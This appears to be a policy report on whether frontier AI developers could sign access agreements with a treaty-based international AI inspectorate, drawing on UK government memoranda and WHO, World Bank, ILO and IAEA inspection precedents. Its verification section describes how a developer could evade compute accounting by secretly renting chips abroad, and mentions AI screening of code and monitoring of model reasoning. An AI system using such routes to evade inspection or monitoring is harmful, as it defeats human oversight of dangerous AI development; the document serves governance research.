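# Direct agreements between AI companies and an international verification body

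## What a direct agreement is and what AI companies have signed so far

A direct access agreement is an agreement between an AI company and an international inspection body that lets the body's staff enter the company's offices, examine its data centres or test its models. No state is a party to it. The name used here is descriptive, as the practice has no settled term because, as of December 2026, no AI company is publicly known to have signed such an agreement. A small number of private firms, most of them American, build the strongest AI systems, usually called frontier models, and these firms control the access needed to check how they test and guard their models. A government can order its own firms to give that access, but an international body can get it only if a government gives the order on its behalf or the company agrees.

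In a hypothetical case, a developer incorporated in Delaware trains its models in Texas data centres and has an office in London. Twenty countries, not including the United States, have founded an inspectorate by treaty. This is an international body, based in Geneva, whose staff check whether AI developers keep to agreed rules or to their own declared commitments. The developer signs an agreement with the inspectorate that gives inspectors access to the London office, the Texas data centres and the models. The US government is not a party to the agreement, but the United States is still the developer's home state, meaning the country where the company is incorporated or has its headquarters, and whose law it must obey first.

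### The usual route runs through states

The established way to get arms control inspectors into private plants is for states to sign a treaty and then pass laws that require their own firms to admit the inspectors. A chemical plant in Texas admits inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) because an American statute requires it to, and Congress passed the statute because the United States had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise makes its safeguards agreements with states, and each state is responsible for the nuclear operators on its territory. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, estimates that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, and that the OPCW has about 100 international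 civil servants for its verification work. The paper also cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors monitored a Hercules plant in Utah. Hercules was a private company, and it had Soviet inspectors at its plant because the American government had agreed to this.

This route gives the Geneva inspectorate no right of access in Texas. The United States has not joined, so no American statute requires the developer to let inspectors in.

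In arms control, states have usually inspected each other rather than relied on an international body. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts who does the inspecting in 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 have the two parties inspecting each other. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty does it in 26%, and an existing outside body does it in 21%. Bodies of either sort run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but they conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, which take place when one state suspects another of cheating.

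These figures call for some caution. They come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked from the same 99 mechanisms, give the number of treaties as 33. The counts record what states chose, not how well it worked. A database of arms control treaties is unlikely to list a company as a party, so the absence of direct agreements from it proves little. The figures do indicate that states use institutional inspectors far more often in multilateral mechanisms (47%) than in bilateral ones (5%). Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer two reasons: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and other states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The second reason would also apply to a company that wants people outside its home state to believe what it says about its models.

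The same authors point to two weaknesses of the treaty route that make a direct agreement look more attractive. First, states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. Second, the inspection protocols of the chemical weapons treaty have largely held up since 1997 because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The members of a worldwide convention cannot amend it in a week, as two willing parties to a contract can. Still, neither team proposes direct agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new treaty organisation modelled on the OPCW. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with oversight between a government and a laboratory, and laying the groundwork for an international AI inspectorate over the longer term. A direct access agreement would instead be between the laboratory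 and the inspectorate, without the government.

### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

The idea that companies could begin before states do dates back to at least May 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. As a first step, companies could "voluntarily agree to begin implementing" parts of the rules that such an agency might later impose, and individual countries could follow.

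The passage describes two steps, neither of which is an offer to let international inspectors in, though people sometimes read it that way. At the first step, firms would adopt the agency's likely rules in advance, alone or by agreement among themselves, because there is no agency yet to sign with. At the second, countries would act one by one, which is still the treaty route, with the treaty left for later. The passage does show that a leading developer thought a firm's consent could come before any law. It does not address whether a firm could owe that consent to an international body, or what would happen if the firm withdrew it.

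In 2026, OpenAI's Altman again used the IAEA comparison, calling in the Financial Times for an IAEA-style international forum that would use access to models and markets as leverage, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. The same article reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block a release, patterned on the American aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, preferred a body funded by industry and overseen by government, starting with voluntary reviews. All three wanted the United States in charge.

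In June 2026 the companies took a version of this to the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, the hope was that common standards would help secure continued access to frontier models. Access here meant that countries could go on using the models, whereas in 2023 it meant that inspectors would get access to the firms' systems. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board coordinates national financial authorities but does not inspect banks itself. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) described the plan as a request that governments share some oversight responsibilities with the companies, and urged the leaders to accept it only if governments and civil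 society took part and the results were enforceable.

### Three kinds of agreement that exist

What AI companies have signed falls into three kinds, according to who is on the other side.

Some agreements are with private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and has had access at Anthropic. Legally, these are dealings between two private parties under some state's ordinary law. The evaluator has no public powers. If the company stops cooperating, the evaluator can only use whatever remedies the contract provides and say publicly that the cooperation has stopped.

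Other agreements are with the company's own government. In the United States, companies sign with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute called them memoranda of understanding and described them as a framework for receiving major new models before and after public release. It did not publish the texts, so an outsider drafting a similar agreement can learn that early access is possible, but little about what each side owes the other.

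The third counterparty is a foreign government. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the AI Security Institute, has published the texts of its memoranda with three developers. They deserve a close reading because each is between an AI company and a public authority outside the United States, and the American government is not a signatory.

The first was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Amodei and the British technology secretary signed on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns public services, science and start-ups. Under one paragraph, the ministry and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through the company's partnership with the Institute. The memorandum does not mention which models the Institute may see, or when.

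DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, is looser still. The two sides will collaborate to understand and reduce security risks, and this "may include" a larger partnership with the Institute and a new programme for sharing technical information.

Google's December 2025 agreement goes furthest. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the Institute, and runs for 36 months. The parties are the Secretary of State, acting on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The ministry's counterparty is therefore the American company, although DeepMind works from London. Anyone drafting for the invented developer would want the same, since a promise from a London subsidiary might not cover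 data centres in Texas owned by another company in the group.

The three use almost the same wording on legal force. Each is "voluntary, not legally binding" and does not affect binding agreements. The Australian government's April 2026 memorandum with Anthropic is a statement of intent that "is not intended to have legal effect" (Australian Government, 2026). If Google stopped giving the Institute its models tomorrow, the ministry could object politically but would have no claim in court. None of the four texts names a governing law or a way of settling disputes, as expected for texts that create no legal duties. They also don't provide for data centre visits, set a notice period before a release, or give foreign officials the right to enter a building.

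The paper still has some value, since the reservation about binding agreements leaves room for separate contracts on matters such as confidentiality. The Google text also requires a data-sharing agreement before the parties process any personal data between them. *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, in which the AI Security Institute announced its own research memorandum with the company, described two years of collaboration that already included work on testing frontier models, so the company had been cooperating without a published promise to do so. The new memorandum added shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and a programme on monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer.

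A firm that owes nothing to a foreign ministry probably does this partly because of what else the documents cover. The Google memorandum also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to British departments and a version of the company's model built around the national curriculum. OpenAI's covers data-centre sites and the use of its models across government. Each text contains a disclaimer about public contracts, and there is no reason to doubt it as a matter of procurement law, but a company that hopes to sell to a government and build on its territory has an incentive to keep that government's testers content. A government can also legislate. The Geneva inspectorate would have no schools or ministries to equip with software and no power to legislate, so wording that works between Google and the British state would leave it with very little. It would therefore need firmer terms than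 any of the published memoranda contain.

The US government also has some part in the British arrangements, although it did not sign them. Google DeepMind undertakes in its memorandum to support the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the British government, the two governments promise to advance the partnership between the American centre and the British institute, with shared work on measurement and exchanges of staff. American firms have been opening their models to the testers of a close ally whose cooperation Washington had endorsed in writing, and the White House has still asked for models to be held back from those testers. An inspectorate that the United States had declined to join would start from a worse position than the British testers.

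### The missing fourth kind, and who is asking for it

An agreement with an international body would be a fourth kind, but the first obstacle is that no international AI inspectorate exists to sign one. Calls for such a body grew louder in the autumn of 2026. The most specific was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued by a group of national leaders in September. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators sufficient access. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and call states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The Finnish copy of 21 September carries signatures from twenty countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch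 government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

The verbs in that sentence are weak. States could explore creating an institution without creating one, and a body could "enable" verification by publishing methods for national agencies to use, without employing any inspectors. The list of signatories matters more here. As Stanciuc noted at the time, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. If the states on the list went ahead by themselves, their inspectorate would be much like the invented one in Geneva, with a respectable membership that left out the home states of most of the companies it would want to inspect. A treaty would not give it access in those states, where access mattered most, so a direct agreement would be one of the few ways to get it.

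In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework, open to all countries, for dealing with the dangers of AI. He said humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Like the leaders in September, he addressed his appeal to states.

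AI companies have had good occasions to offer an international body the right to inspect them, but none is publicly known to have used one. The best was on 23 September 2026, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had announced both Amodei and Altman as speakers. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports that Amodei, appearing by video, urged the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He told the members that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities, publishes its risk reports, and would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe. These commitments concern what the company does and discloses. The agreements he proposed were for governments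 to make with each other, and national authorities alone could enforce a ban on a weapon.

A week later, after a meeting at the White House, leading technology firms signed an accord to police themselves, with no outside inspector. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called the accord "morally binding".

The closest existing document to a direct agreement is a declaration that heads of state and government and company chiefs signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten firms the next day, so the list may still have been changing. Neither source counts the American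 and Chinese governments, Google or Meta among the signatories, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

The companies limited their promise in ways that matter to anyone drafting a direct agreement. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Oversight belongs to "competent national authorities". An international inspectorate might count as an independent evaluator, but a company that preferred its existing arrangements could refuse an inspection without breaking the promise. The signatories went slightly further on reporting serious incidents, agreeing on the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what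 its scope could be".

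## Whether a contract can do the job: international bodies that already inspect firms by consent

The Geneva inspectorate could not order the Delaware developer to admit anyone. Other international bodies also lack that power over private firms, but their staff can inspect factories and accounts because the firms agreed to it beforehand. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects medicine makers, the World Bank audits contractors, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) sends assessors into clothing factories. The IAEA, whose inspectors otherwise deal with states, has asked for information about suspicious orders that companies receive. Nobody designed these schemes for firms as rich or as secretive as frontier AI developers, so it is important to examine what a firm loses under each scheme if it refuses.

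### Medicine makers that apply for inspection

UN agencies and aid funds buy medicines and vaccines for countries whose own regulators often cannot check them. About 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). WHO began vetting vaccines for UNICEF in 1987 and has since extended the programme, called prequalification, to medicines, diagnostic tests, mosquito nets and other products. Manufacturers apply voluntarily. If a product passes, WHO puts it on a public list and UN agencies may buy it. By the end of 2025 the list held more than 1,700 products.

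WHO starts the process by publishing an invitation for the kinds of product it wants. For products such as human insulin, WHO's *Pilot prequalification procedure overview* puts a meeting between the manufacturer and WHO's staff before the formal expression of interest. Once WHO has accepted the application, assessors study the manufacturer's data on the product, laboratories may test samples, and inspectors visit the factory to check whether it follows good manufacturing practice, the international rules for making medicines to a consistent standard. Inspectors may also visit the contract firms that ran the manufacturer's studies. A process chart that WHO (2024) presented shows routine inspections, special inspections, annual reports and complaint handling after the product is listed, so a manufacturer that applies accepts an open-ended series of visits.

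WHO publishes a version of the inspection report. Its 13-page report on Ipca Laboratories, an Indian company, names the site and the production block that inspectors visited over five days in June 2025. Its report on Hetero Labs describes a two-day visit in November 2025 to an Indian plant that makes chemical ingredients for other drug manufacturers. WHO had last inspected that plant in person in October 2017 and had reviewed it on paper in October 2022.

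WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, of which 135 were on site, 50 were based on documents and one used a live remote link, and it published 111 reports (*Department of Regulation and Prequalification*, 2026). *Update on medical devices inspections* (Boeuf, 2024) reports that device inspectors reached about 20% of the sites in their portfolio that year, with 11 repeat inspections, 6 first inspections and 2 prompted by a specific concern. At that rate, inspectors reach a site about once every five years. This may be tolerable for a factory that makes the same product throughout, but an AI developer can replace its best model several times in that period. The process is also slow, with diagnostic tests listed in 2025 taking a median of 468 days, although WHO's own share of the work took a median of 95. An AI inspectorate could copy WHO's steps, but it would have to complete them much faster.

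Manufacturers accept all this because of the buyers. Health Policy Watch reported in 2022 that the programme had fostered a market worth $3.5 billion in low- and middle-income countries. A listing also speeds up national approval. Under a procedure that WHO (2020) sets out, the manufacturer signs a consent form that lets WHO share its findings confidentially with national regulators, who give their own undertakings. Regulators made 198 registrations through such collaborative procedures in 2025. Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, in only 12 working days by drawing on the assessments of other trusted regulators.

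A manufacturer that refuses an inspection does not get on WHO's list, and if it is already listed, WHO can suspend or delist it. WHO's inspectors can also publish a notice of concern. The penalty is the loss of one group of customers, and the firm may still sell wherever a national regulator allows it, because WHO is not a regulator and its listing does not replace national approval.

The manufacturer's government is not a party to the application and does not have to approve it. It has little reason to object, since a listing usually leads to more exports. The American drug company Gilead dealt directly with WHO to get lenacapavir listed in 2025, after the United States had given notice that it was leaving the organization. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to the invented case, but it is weak evidence. A listing does not by itself mean that WHO's inspectors visited an American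 plant. The US government also has much less reason to worry about foreigners seeing how a firm makes tablets than how it trains a frontier model.

### Contractors that open their books to the World Bank

The World Bank lends money to governments, which then hire firms to build roads or power lines. The Bank's procurement rules require the government's tender documents and contracts to include a clause that lets the Bank inspect a firm's accounts and records relating to the bid and the work, and have its own auditors examine them. The clause also covers subcontractors and agents. A firm accepts it by bidding, so it consents before anyone suspects it of anything. The Bank has this right of inspection even though it is not a party to the contract, which is between the firm and the government.

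The right covers only papers connected with the project that the Bank is financing. But refusing the auditors is a separate offence under the Bank's rules, which list obstruction as a form of misconduct alongside corruption, fraud, collusion and coercion. Obstruction includes acts intended to impede the Bank's inspection and audit rights. A firm with something to hide therefore gains little by refusing, because refusal can bring the same penalty as fraud.

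That penalty is exclusion from Bank-financed contracts. A Bank official decides each case based on the investigators' evidence, and a firm can contest the decision before a separate Sanctions Board. The usual starting point for the length of an exclusion is three years, after which the firm must satisfy the Bank that it has reformed before it can bid again. Under a 2010 agreement, four regional development banks also exclude firms that the World Bank has excluded for more than a year. The Bank publishes the names of the firms and individuals it sanctions. It has sanctioned a few dozen a year recently, compared with 83 in its 2018 financial year.

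The Siemens case suggests how much this is worth to a large company. After Bank investigators looked into corruption by a Siemens subsidiary in a Moscow transport project, the German parent settled in July 2009. It agreed to stay out of Bank-financed tenders for two years and to pay $100 million over 15 years towards anti-corruption work, while its Russian subsidiary faced exclusion for up to four years. No court ordered any of this. But Siemens had already settled with American and German authorities over bribery across its business, paying $800 million in the United States alone. It badly needed to show it had changed, so it is hard to know how much it would have conceded under pressure from the Bank alone.

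The Bank audits German contractors without asking Germany for permission, though it passes evidence to national prosecutors. But nearly every government whose firms bid for its projects is a member of the Bank and has accepted the system as a whole, even when it has no say in a particular audit. The Geneva inspectorate could not count on the same acceptance from the US government.

### Clothing factories in Better Work

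The ILO runs Better Work with the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for lending to private firms. A factory that enrols pays a fee and admits assessors, who arrive unannounced and typically spend two days reading documents, walking the factory floor and interviewing managers and workers. They compare what they find with the ILO's core labour standards and the country's own labour law. The factory receives a report, then advice on fixing the problems. Foreign clothing brands can obtain the report with the factory's permission, and many accept it in place of their own audits, so the factory has fewer near-identical inspections.

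Better Work cannot fine or close a factory. A factory that drops out may lose orders if its customers care about the assessments, but otherwise it may lose nothing. It also does not have the obligations to brands that it would have under the Bangladesh factory safety accord, a binding contract between brands and trade unions.

Several governments have made up for this weakness by making participation compulsory. Cambodia, where the ILO began the work in 2001, requires it of factories that export clothing, and Jordan adopted a similar rule. In Haiti the pressure came from the United States, the factories' main market, where a 2008 law let in Haitian clothing duty-free on condition that the producers took part in an ILO inspection programme. A factory owner could refuse, but would then have to pay duty that participating competitors did not.

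The factory's own government is also closely involved. Better Work sets up in a country with that government's agreement, works with its labour ministry, and reports the most serious abuses to it. The programme is good evidence that firms will accept unannounced visits and private interviews with staff, both of which an AI inspectorate would want. It is much weaker evidence than prequalification that inspection by consent can work without the home state.

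### Companies that pass on suspicious orders

The IAEA is the only one of the four bodies that verifies arms control commitments. It turned to companies because its inspections of declared plants had missed Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light in December 2003 along with a network of traders operating across several countries. In November 2004 the agency set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. Two years later it began an outreach programme to collect information from states and companies, according to *Unfair Trade* by the unit's head, Tarvainen (2009). The agency assumed that anyone building a secret programme would have to buy sensitive parts on the open market and would leave traces.

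Companies see many of these traces before anyone else. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes a European manufacturer of vacuum equipment whose sales offices received a burst of identical enquiries in October 2006 from trading companies in Pakistan and Dubai. Each enquiry for pumps and repair kits looked ordinary on its own, but the firm's central export control office collected them, noticed the repetition and suspected that the goods were for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. It told the sales offices not to supply them and notified the authorities. Smugglers sent less than 0.1 percent of the enquiries the firm received. An inspector at a declared nuclear plant could not have found these enquiries, because no goods ever arrived.

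The IAEA wanted records of such unfilled enquiries. By the end of 2007 it had contacted some 20 states, and several were passing on enquiries that their companies had turned down. Tarvainen does not say how many companies were involved. In this account, the agency also worked mainly through governments, inviting states to take part and agreeing the confidentiality rules with them. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Discussion*, describe the programme as a voluntary mechanism for both states and companies, so some firms may deal with the agency directly. Companies hand over information, but the programme gives the agency no right to visit them.

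The IAEA's staff proposed that its governing board make a general request for all member states to provide trade information voluntarily, including information from commercial suppliers. Individual governments showed interest, but the committee that considered the proposal could not agree on any recommendation. The agency continued anyway, and *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018) counts about 90 trade analysis reports in 2017. These reports also draw on public trade records and other sources, so the figure does not show how much the companies contributed.

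The agency can give a company almost nothing in return and has nothing to take away. Firms have other reasons to watch for suspicious buyers. Tarvainen mentions penalties that governments impose: fines of up to $100 million, blacklisting and the loss of export privileges. For *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls*, Dorawa and Wallace (2023) interviewed six specialists about why firms attend government training on export rules. The specialists described much the same penalties, and said that some states give firms that attend faster access to licensing officials. American vendors of nuclear reactors, by contrast, have no legal duties under international safeguards, because the burden falls on the buyer, and many of the newer vendors have little experience of safeguards. So the closest precedent for a verification body dealing with companies relies on export laws that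 the companies' own governments enforce.

### What an AI inspectorate could offer in exchange

The strength of a contract depends on what a firm would lose by breaking it, and a different party controls that loss in each of these four schemes.

| Scheme | What a firm loses by refusing | Who controls it | The firm's own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO prequalification | Sales to UN agencies and other buyers that use the list | The buyers | Regulates the firm separately |
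| World Bank audits | Contracts financed by development banks | The Bank and its regional counterparts | Belongs to the Bank and may prosecute |
| Better Work | Orders from brands, and in some countries export rights or tariff relief | Brands and governments | Invites the programme and sometimes makes it compulsory |
| IAEA outreach | Nothing that the IAEA can withhold | Nobody at the IAEA | Passes on information and enforces export controls |

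The World Bank has the most leverage over firms because it both inspects them and controls the money. WHO depends on outside buyers to follow its list. Some of the largest buyers, including UNICEF, the vaccine fund Gavi and the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also help fund WHO's department, so they have two reasons to want its inspections to be good.

On its own, the Geneva inspectorate would be in much the same position as the IAEA. But its twenty member states buy software for their ministries and could agree to buy AI services only from developers that had passed a recent inspection. This would work like prequalification for vaccines. Each member would have to change its purchasing rules, but the United States would not have to do anything.

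Whether that is enough depends on which countries the twenty are. A company that makes cheap malaria drugs may need UN purchasers to stay in business, but a frontier developer sells to businesses and consumers all over the world. Government contracts in twenty mid-sized economies might persuade it to let inspectors test models in its London office, but probably not to accept a permanent inspector in its Texas data centres. The members could apply more pressure by making inspection a condition of selling to anyone on their territory, much as the American law did for Haitian clothing. The developer would then be consenting in roughly the sense that the Haitian factory owner did, and its government might treat the condition as a trade barrier. There would still be no state party to the agreement, but much of its force would come from legislation.

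Members could also offer to accept the inspectorate's findings in place of their own enquiries, so that the developer answers one set of questions instead of many. Few of the twenty are likely to have staff who can test a frontier model, just as most countries cannot fully assess a new medicine. WHO's consent form would work well here, because it lets a company agree to share confidential findings with regulators under stated conditions. This is probably the easiest inducement for members to offer, though it only works if the developer expects to face separate enquiries otherwise.

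Access to advanced chips is, in theory, a stronger inducement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that American allies could join an international AI agency without China, and that existing controls on chip exports could encourage participation. That might persuade governments that need imported chips, but it would have very little effect on an American company building at home. The United States also has the most influence over those controls, and it would be very unlikely to use them to support an inspection body it had declined to join.

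Reputation can also give a company a reason to accept inspection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents and rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and Krawec thinks the prospect of legislation could push them to disclose more. An outside inspector's report would be more believable than a company's own. But a company that gains only reputation from inspection could decide at any point that an unfavourable report would hurt it more than refusing inspection.

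Krawec is less hopeful about inventories of the hardware in data centres, and rates their feasibility as low because they would need a central body "with the power to compel AI developers" to declare their hardware. The experience of WHO and the World Bank suggests that this power is not necessary. WHO cannot compel manufacturers, but they give it detailed files and let it visit their factories because their customers want WHO's approval. A hardware inventory needs a body with some influence over something the developer wants, and law is one of several sources of that influence.

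Contractors agree to World Bank audits when they are seeking a contract. Similarly, a developer is most likely to grant broad access while it wants something from the member states, such as a government contract or a site for a new data centre, and least likely to after an accident. The inspectorate should therefore obtain the full right of access at the start, even if it plans to use only a small part of it for the first year or two.

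### What a contract can and cannot verify

IAEA inspectors check whether a state's declarations are correct, meaning that they are true, and complete, meaning that they leave nothing out. A contract with one company is well suited to checking correctness, because inspectors do not need to know what any other developer is doing. Suppose the Delaware developer promises to run a fixed set of safety tests before it releases any model. Inspectors can read the test records, interview the staff who ran the tests, and check that the released model is the one tested.

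The technical literature on AI verification allows for agreements between companies and an outside verification body. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the party that must prove compliance may be a private institution, and the verifier may be a third party rather than a government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes full-time auditors inside organisations at high risk of carrying out forbidden research. It also proposes AI systems that screen code and report only possible breaches, so that human inspectors need not see trade secrets. An outside inspector would then have to check that the screening ran every time it should. A company could agree to either measure by contract.

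A willing company can also make the inspectors' job easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most of the technical methods they surveyed needed years of further research, but that inspectors could often use greater access instead. With existing equipment, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart had rival states in mind, and a company acting alone would have fewer resources for cheating than a state.

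It is harder to verify that a developer's declaration is complete. The usual proposal is to account for computing power roughly as an auditor accounts for cash. Suppose the developer declares 100,000 chips in Texas. Over a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. If inspectors can match 70 million of these to permitted work, 2 million remain unexplained, so a forbidden training run that needs 20 million cannot have taken place there. But if the developer has secretly rented 30,000 chips in another country, those provide another 21.6 million chip-hours in the same month, which is enough for the run, and the Texas accounts would not reveal them.

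To find the rented chips, inspectors could ask for the kind of access that the World Bank has and look in the developer's accounts for hardware purchases, cloud rental and electricity bills. Employees might also tell them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. Neither method reaches beyond the company, however, and an affiliate that has not signed could hold the lease. Looking for hidden data centres from outside is unreliable, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several smaller sites. For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory onwards. A contract with one developer cannot provide that, because tracking needs the cooperation of the manufacturer and everyone who resells the chips.

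Outreach like the IAEA's could partly solve this problem. Chip sellers and cloud companies could sign their own agreements and report customers they had turned away, as the vacuum manufacturer did. These reports would give inspectors leads about sites that no developer had declared, but would not give them access to those sites.

Companies that never sign are a more serious problem for AI than for medicines. A hospital can protect its patients from badly made drugs by buying only from WHO's list, whatever unlisted manufacturers do. Choosing AI suppliers in the same way would not give people that protection, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon can harm people who are not the developer's customers. The companies that volunteer are also likely to be those with the least to hide. However well written, contracts cannot verify a worldwide limit on training, because they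 would provide almost no information about companies that have not signed.

State programmes are even harder for a contract to cover. The developer cannot promise access to a government laboratory, or to its own models once an army has installed them on a secret network. Its government could also order it to keep its work for the state secret. *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* (Mead) explains that when the IAEA's trade analysts find signs of an undeclared transfer, the agency raises the matter with the state concerned. It can follow up with an inspection. The Geneva inspectorate could ask only the developer. If the developer replied that its government had forbidden it to answer, the inspectors would have no agreement with that government to rely on.

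## Giving the inspectorate the legal capacity to sign

The Geneva inspectorate would have a contract with the developer but no agreement with the US government. Both parties to a contract need the legal capacity to make it. The developer clearly has this capacity, because Delaware law gives corporations the power to contract. The inspectorate's capacity is less clear, because twenty governments created it by treaty, and in some countries a treaty has no effect in court until the legislature acts on it.

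Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. An international body can have it under international law, which governs its dealings with states, and under the law of a particular country, whose courts decide whether its contracts are enforceable there. It can have either kind without the other, and the national kind matters more for a contract with a company.

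### Personality in international law

The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The UN General Assembly requested it after several people working for the UN were killed, including Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. The Assembly asked whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a government responsible for such a death.

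The UN Charter did not settle the question, so the judges looked at what the founding states had set the organisation up to do. Those states had given it organs and special tasks, and had promised to assist it and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. It could not do its work if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. The judges concluded that the UN was a legal person separate from its members but, in the words of the International Court of Justice's summary, "certainly not a super-state". An organisation has only the rights and duties that follow from its purposes and functions, whereas a state has all those that international law recognises.

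The same opinion is the usual source for the doctrine of implied powers. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses. By eleven votes to four, they held that it could also claim for the harm to its staff, though the Charter did not mention this. They reasoned that an organisation has the powers that are essential to its duties "by necessary implication", and that people on dangerous missions had to be able to count on the UN for protection, because relying on their own governments would make them less independent. Judge Hackworth, who dissented, would have implied only those powers needed to carry out an express one.

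The inspectorate could likewise argue that it must be able to sign contracts with developers, since it has no other way into a data centre in Texas. This argument is strong if the treaty gives the inspectorate the job of checking on developers. It is much weaker if the job is to check whether member states keep their promises, because a Delaware company has made none. In 1996 the same court refused to answer WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because WHO's functions covered the weapons' effects on health but not their legality. A developer that wanted to escape its contract could similarly object that signing it was outside the inspectorate's functions.

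The 1949 opinion also gives less support to a body with twenty members. The judges held that the UN had "objective" personality, which even non-members had to accept, because fifty states, the vast majority of the international community, had founded it. Even if the United States accepted the inspectorate as a legal person, it might have few obligations to it. The judges had assumed that the government concerned had broken an obligation to the UN. If Texas police seized an inspector's laptop, the inspectorate would have to identify an obligation that the United States had to a body it never joined.

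### What the founding treaty should state

Founders can avoid most of these arguments with a few sentences in the treaty. Many treaties have a short clause on legal personality. The treaty that set up the Arab Monetary Fund, a lender to Arab governments, gives the Fund "the right to own, contract and litigate". The inspectorate needs a similar clause, but a developer might argue that a general power to contract only covers renting offices and buying computers. Founders would be safer adding that the inspectorate may make agreements with any company, including one from a non-member state, for access to premises, equipment, models, records and staff.

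The inspectorate's purposes under the treaty should include checking developers' own declared commitments as well as rules agreed by the members, since a company from a non-member state may have accepted only its own commitments. The treaty should also name the official who can sign agreements and state whether the governing board must approve each one. Otherwise a developer cannot tell whether the director-general's signature is enough, and a member that disliked the agreement could later claim that it was not.

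Before anyone starts negotiating with a developer, the founders should also give the inspectorate the power to promise that parts of an inspection report will stay confidential. It cannot honestly make that promise if the treaty entitles every member to see every report.

### Why a treaty is not enough in an English court

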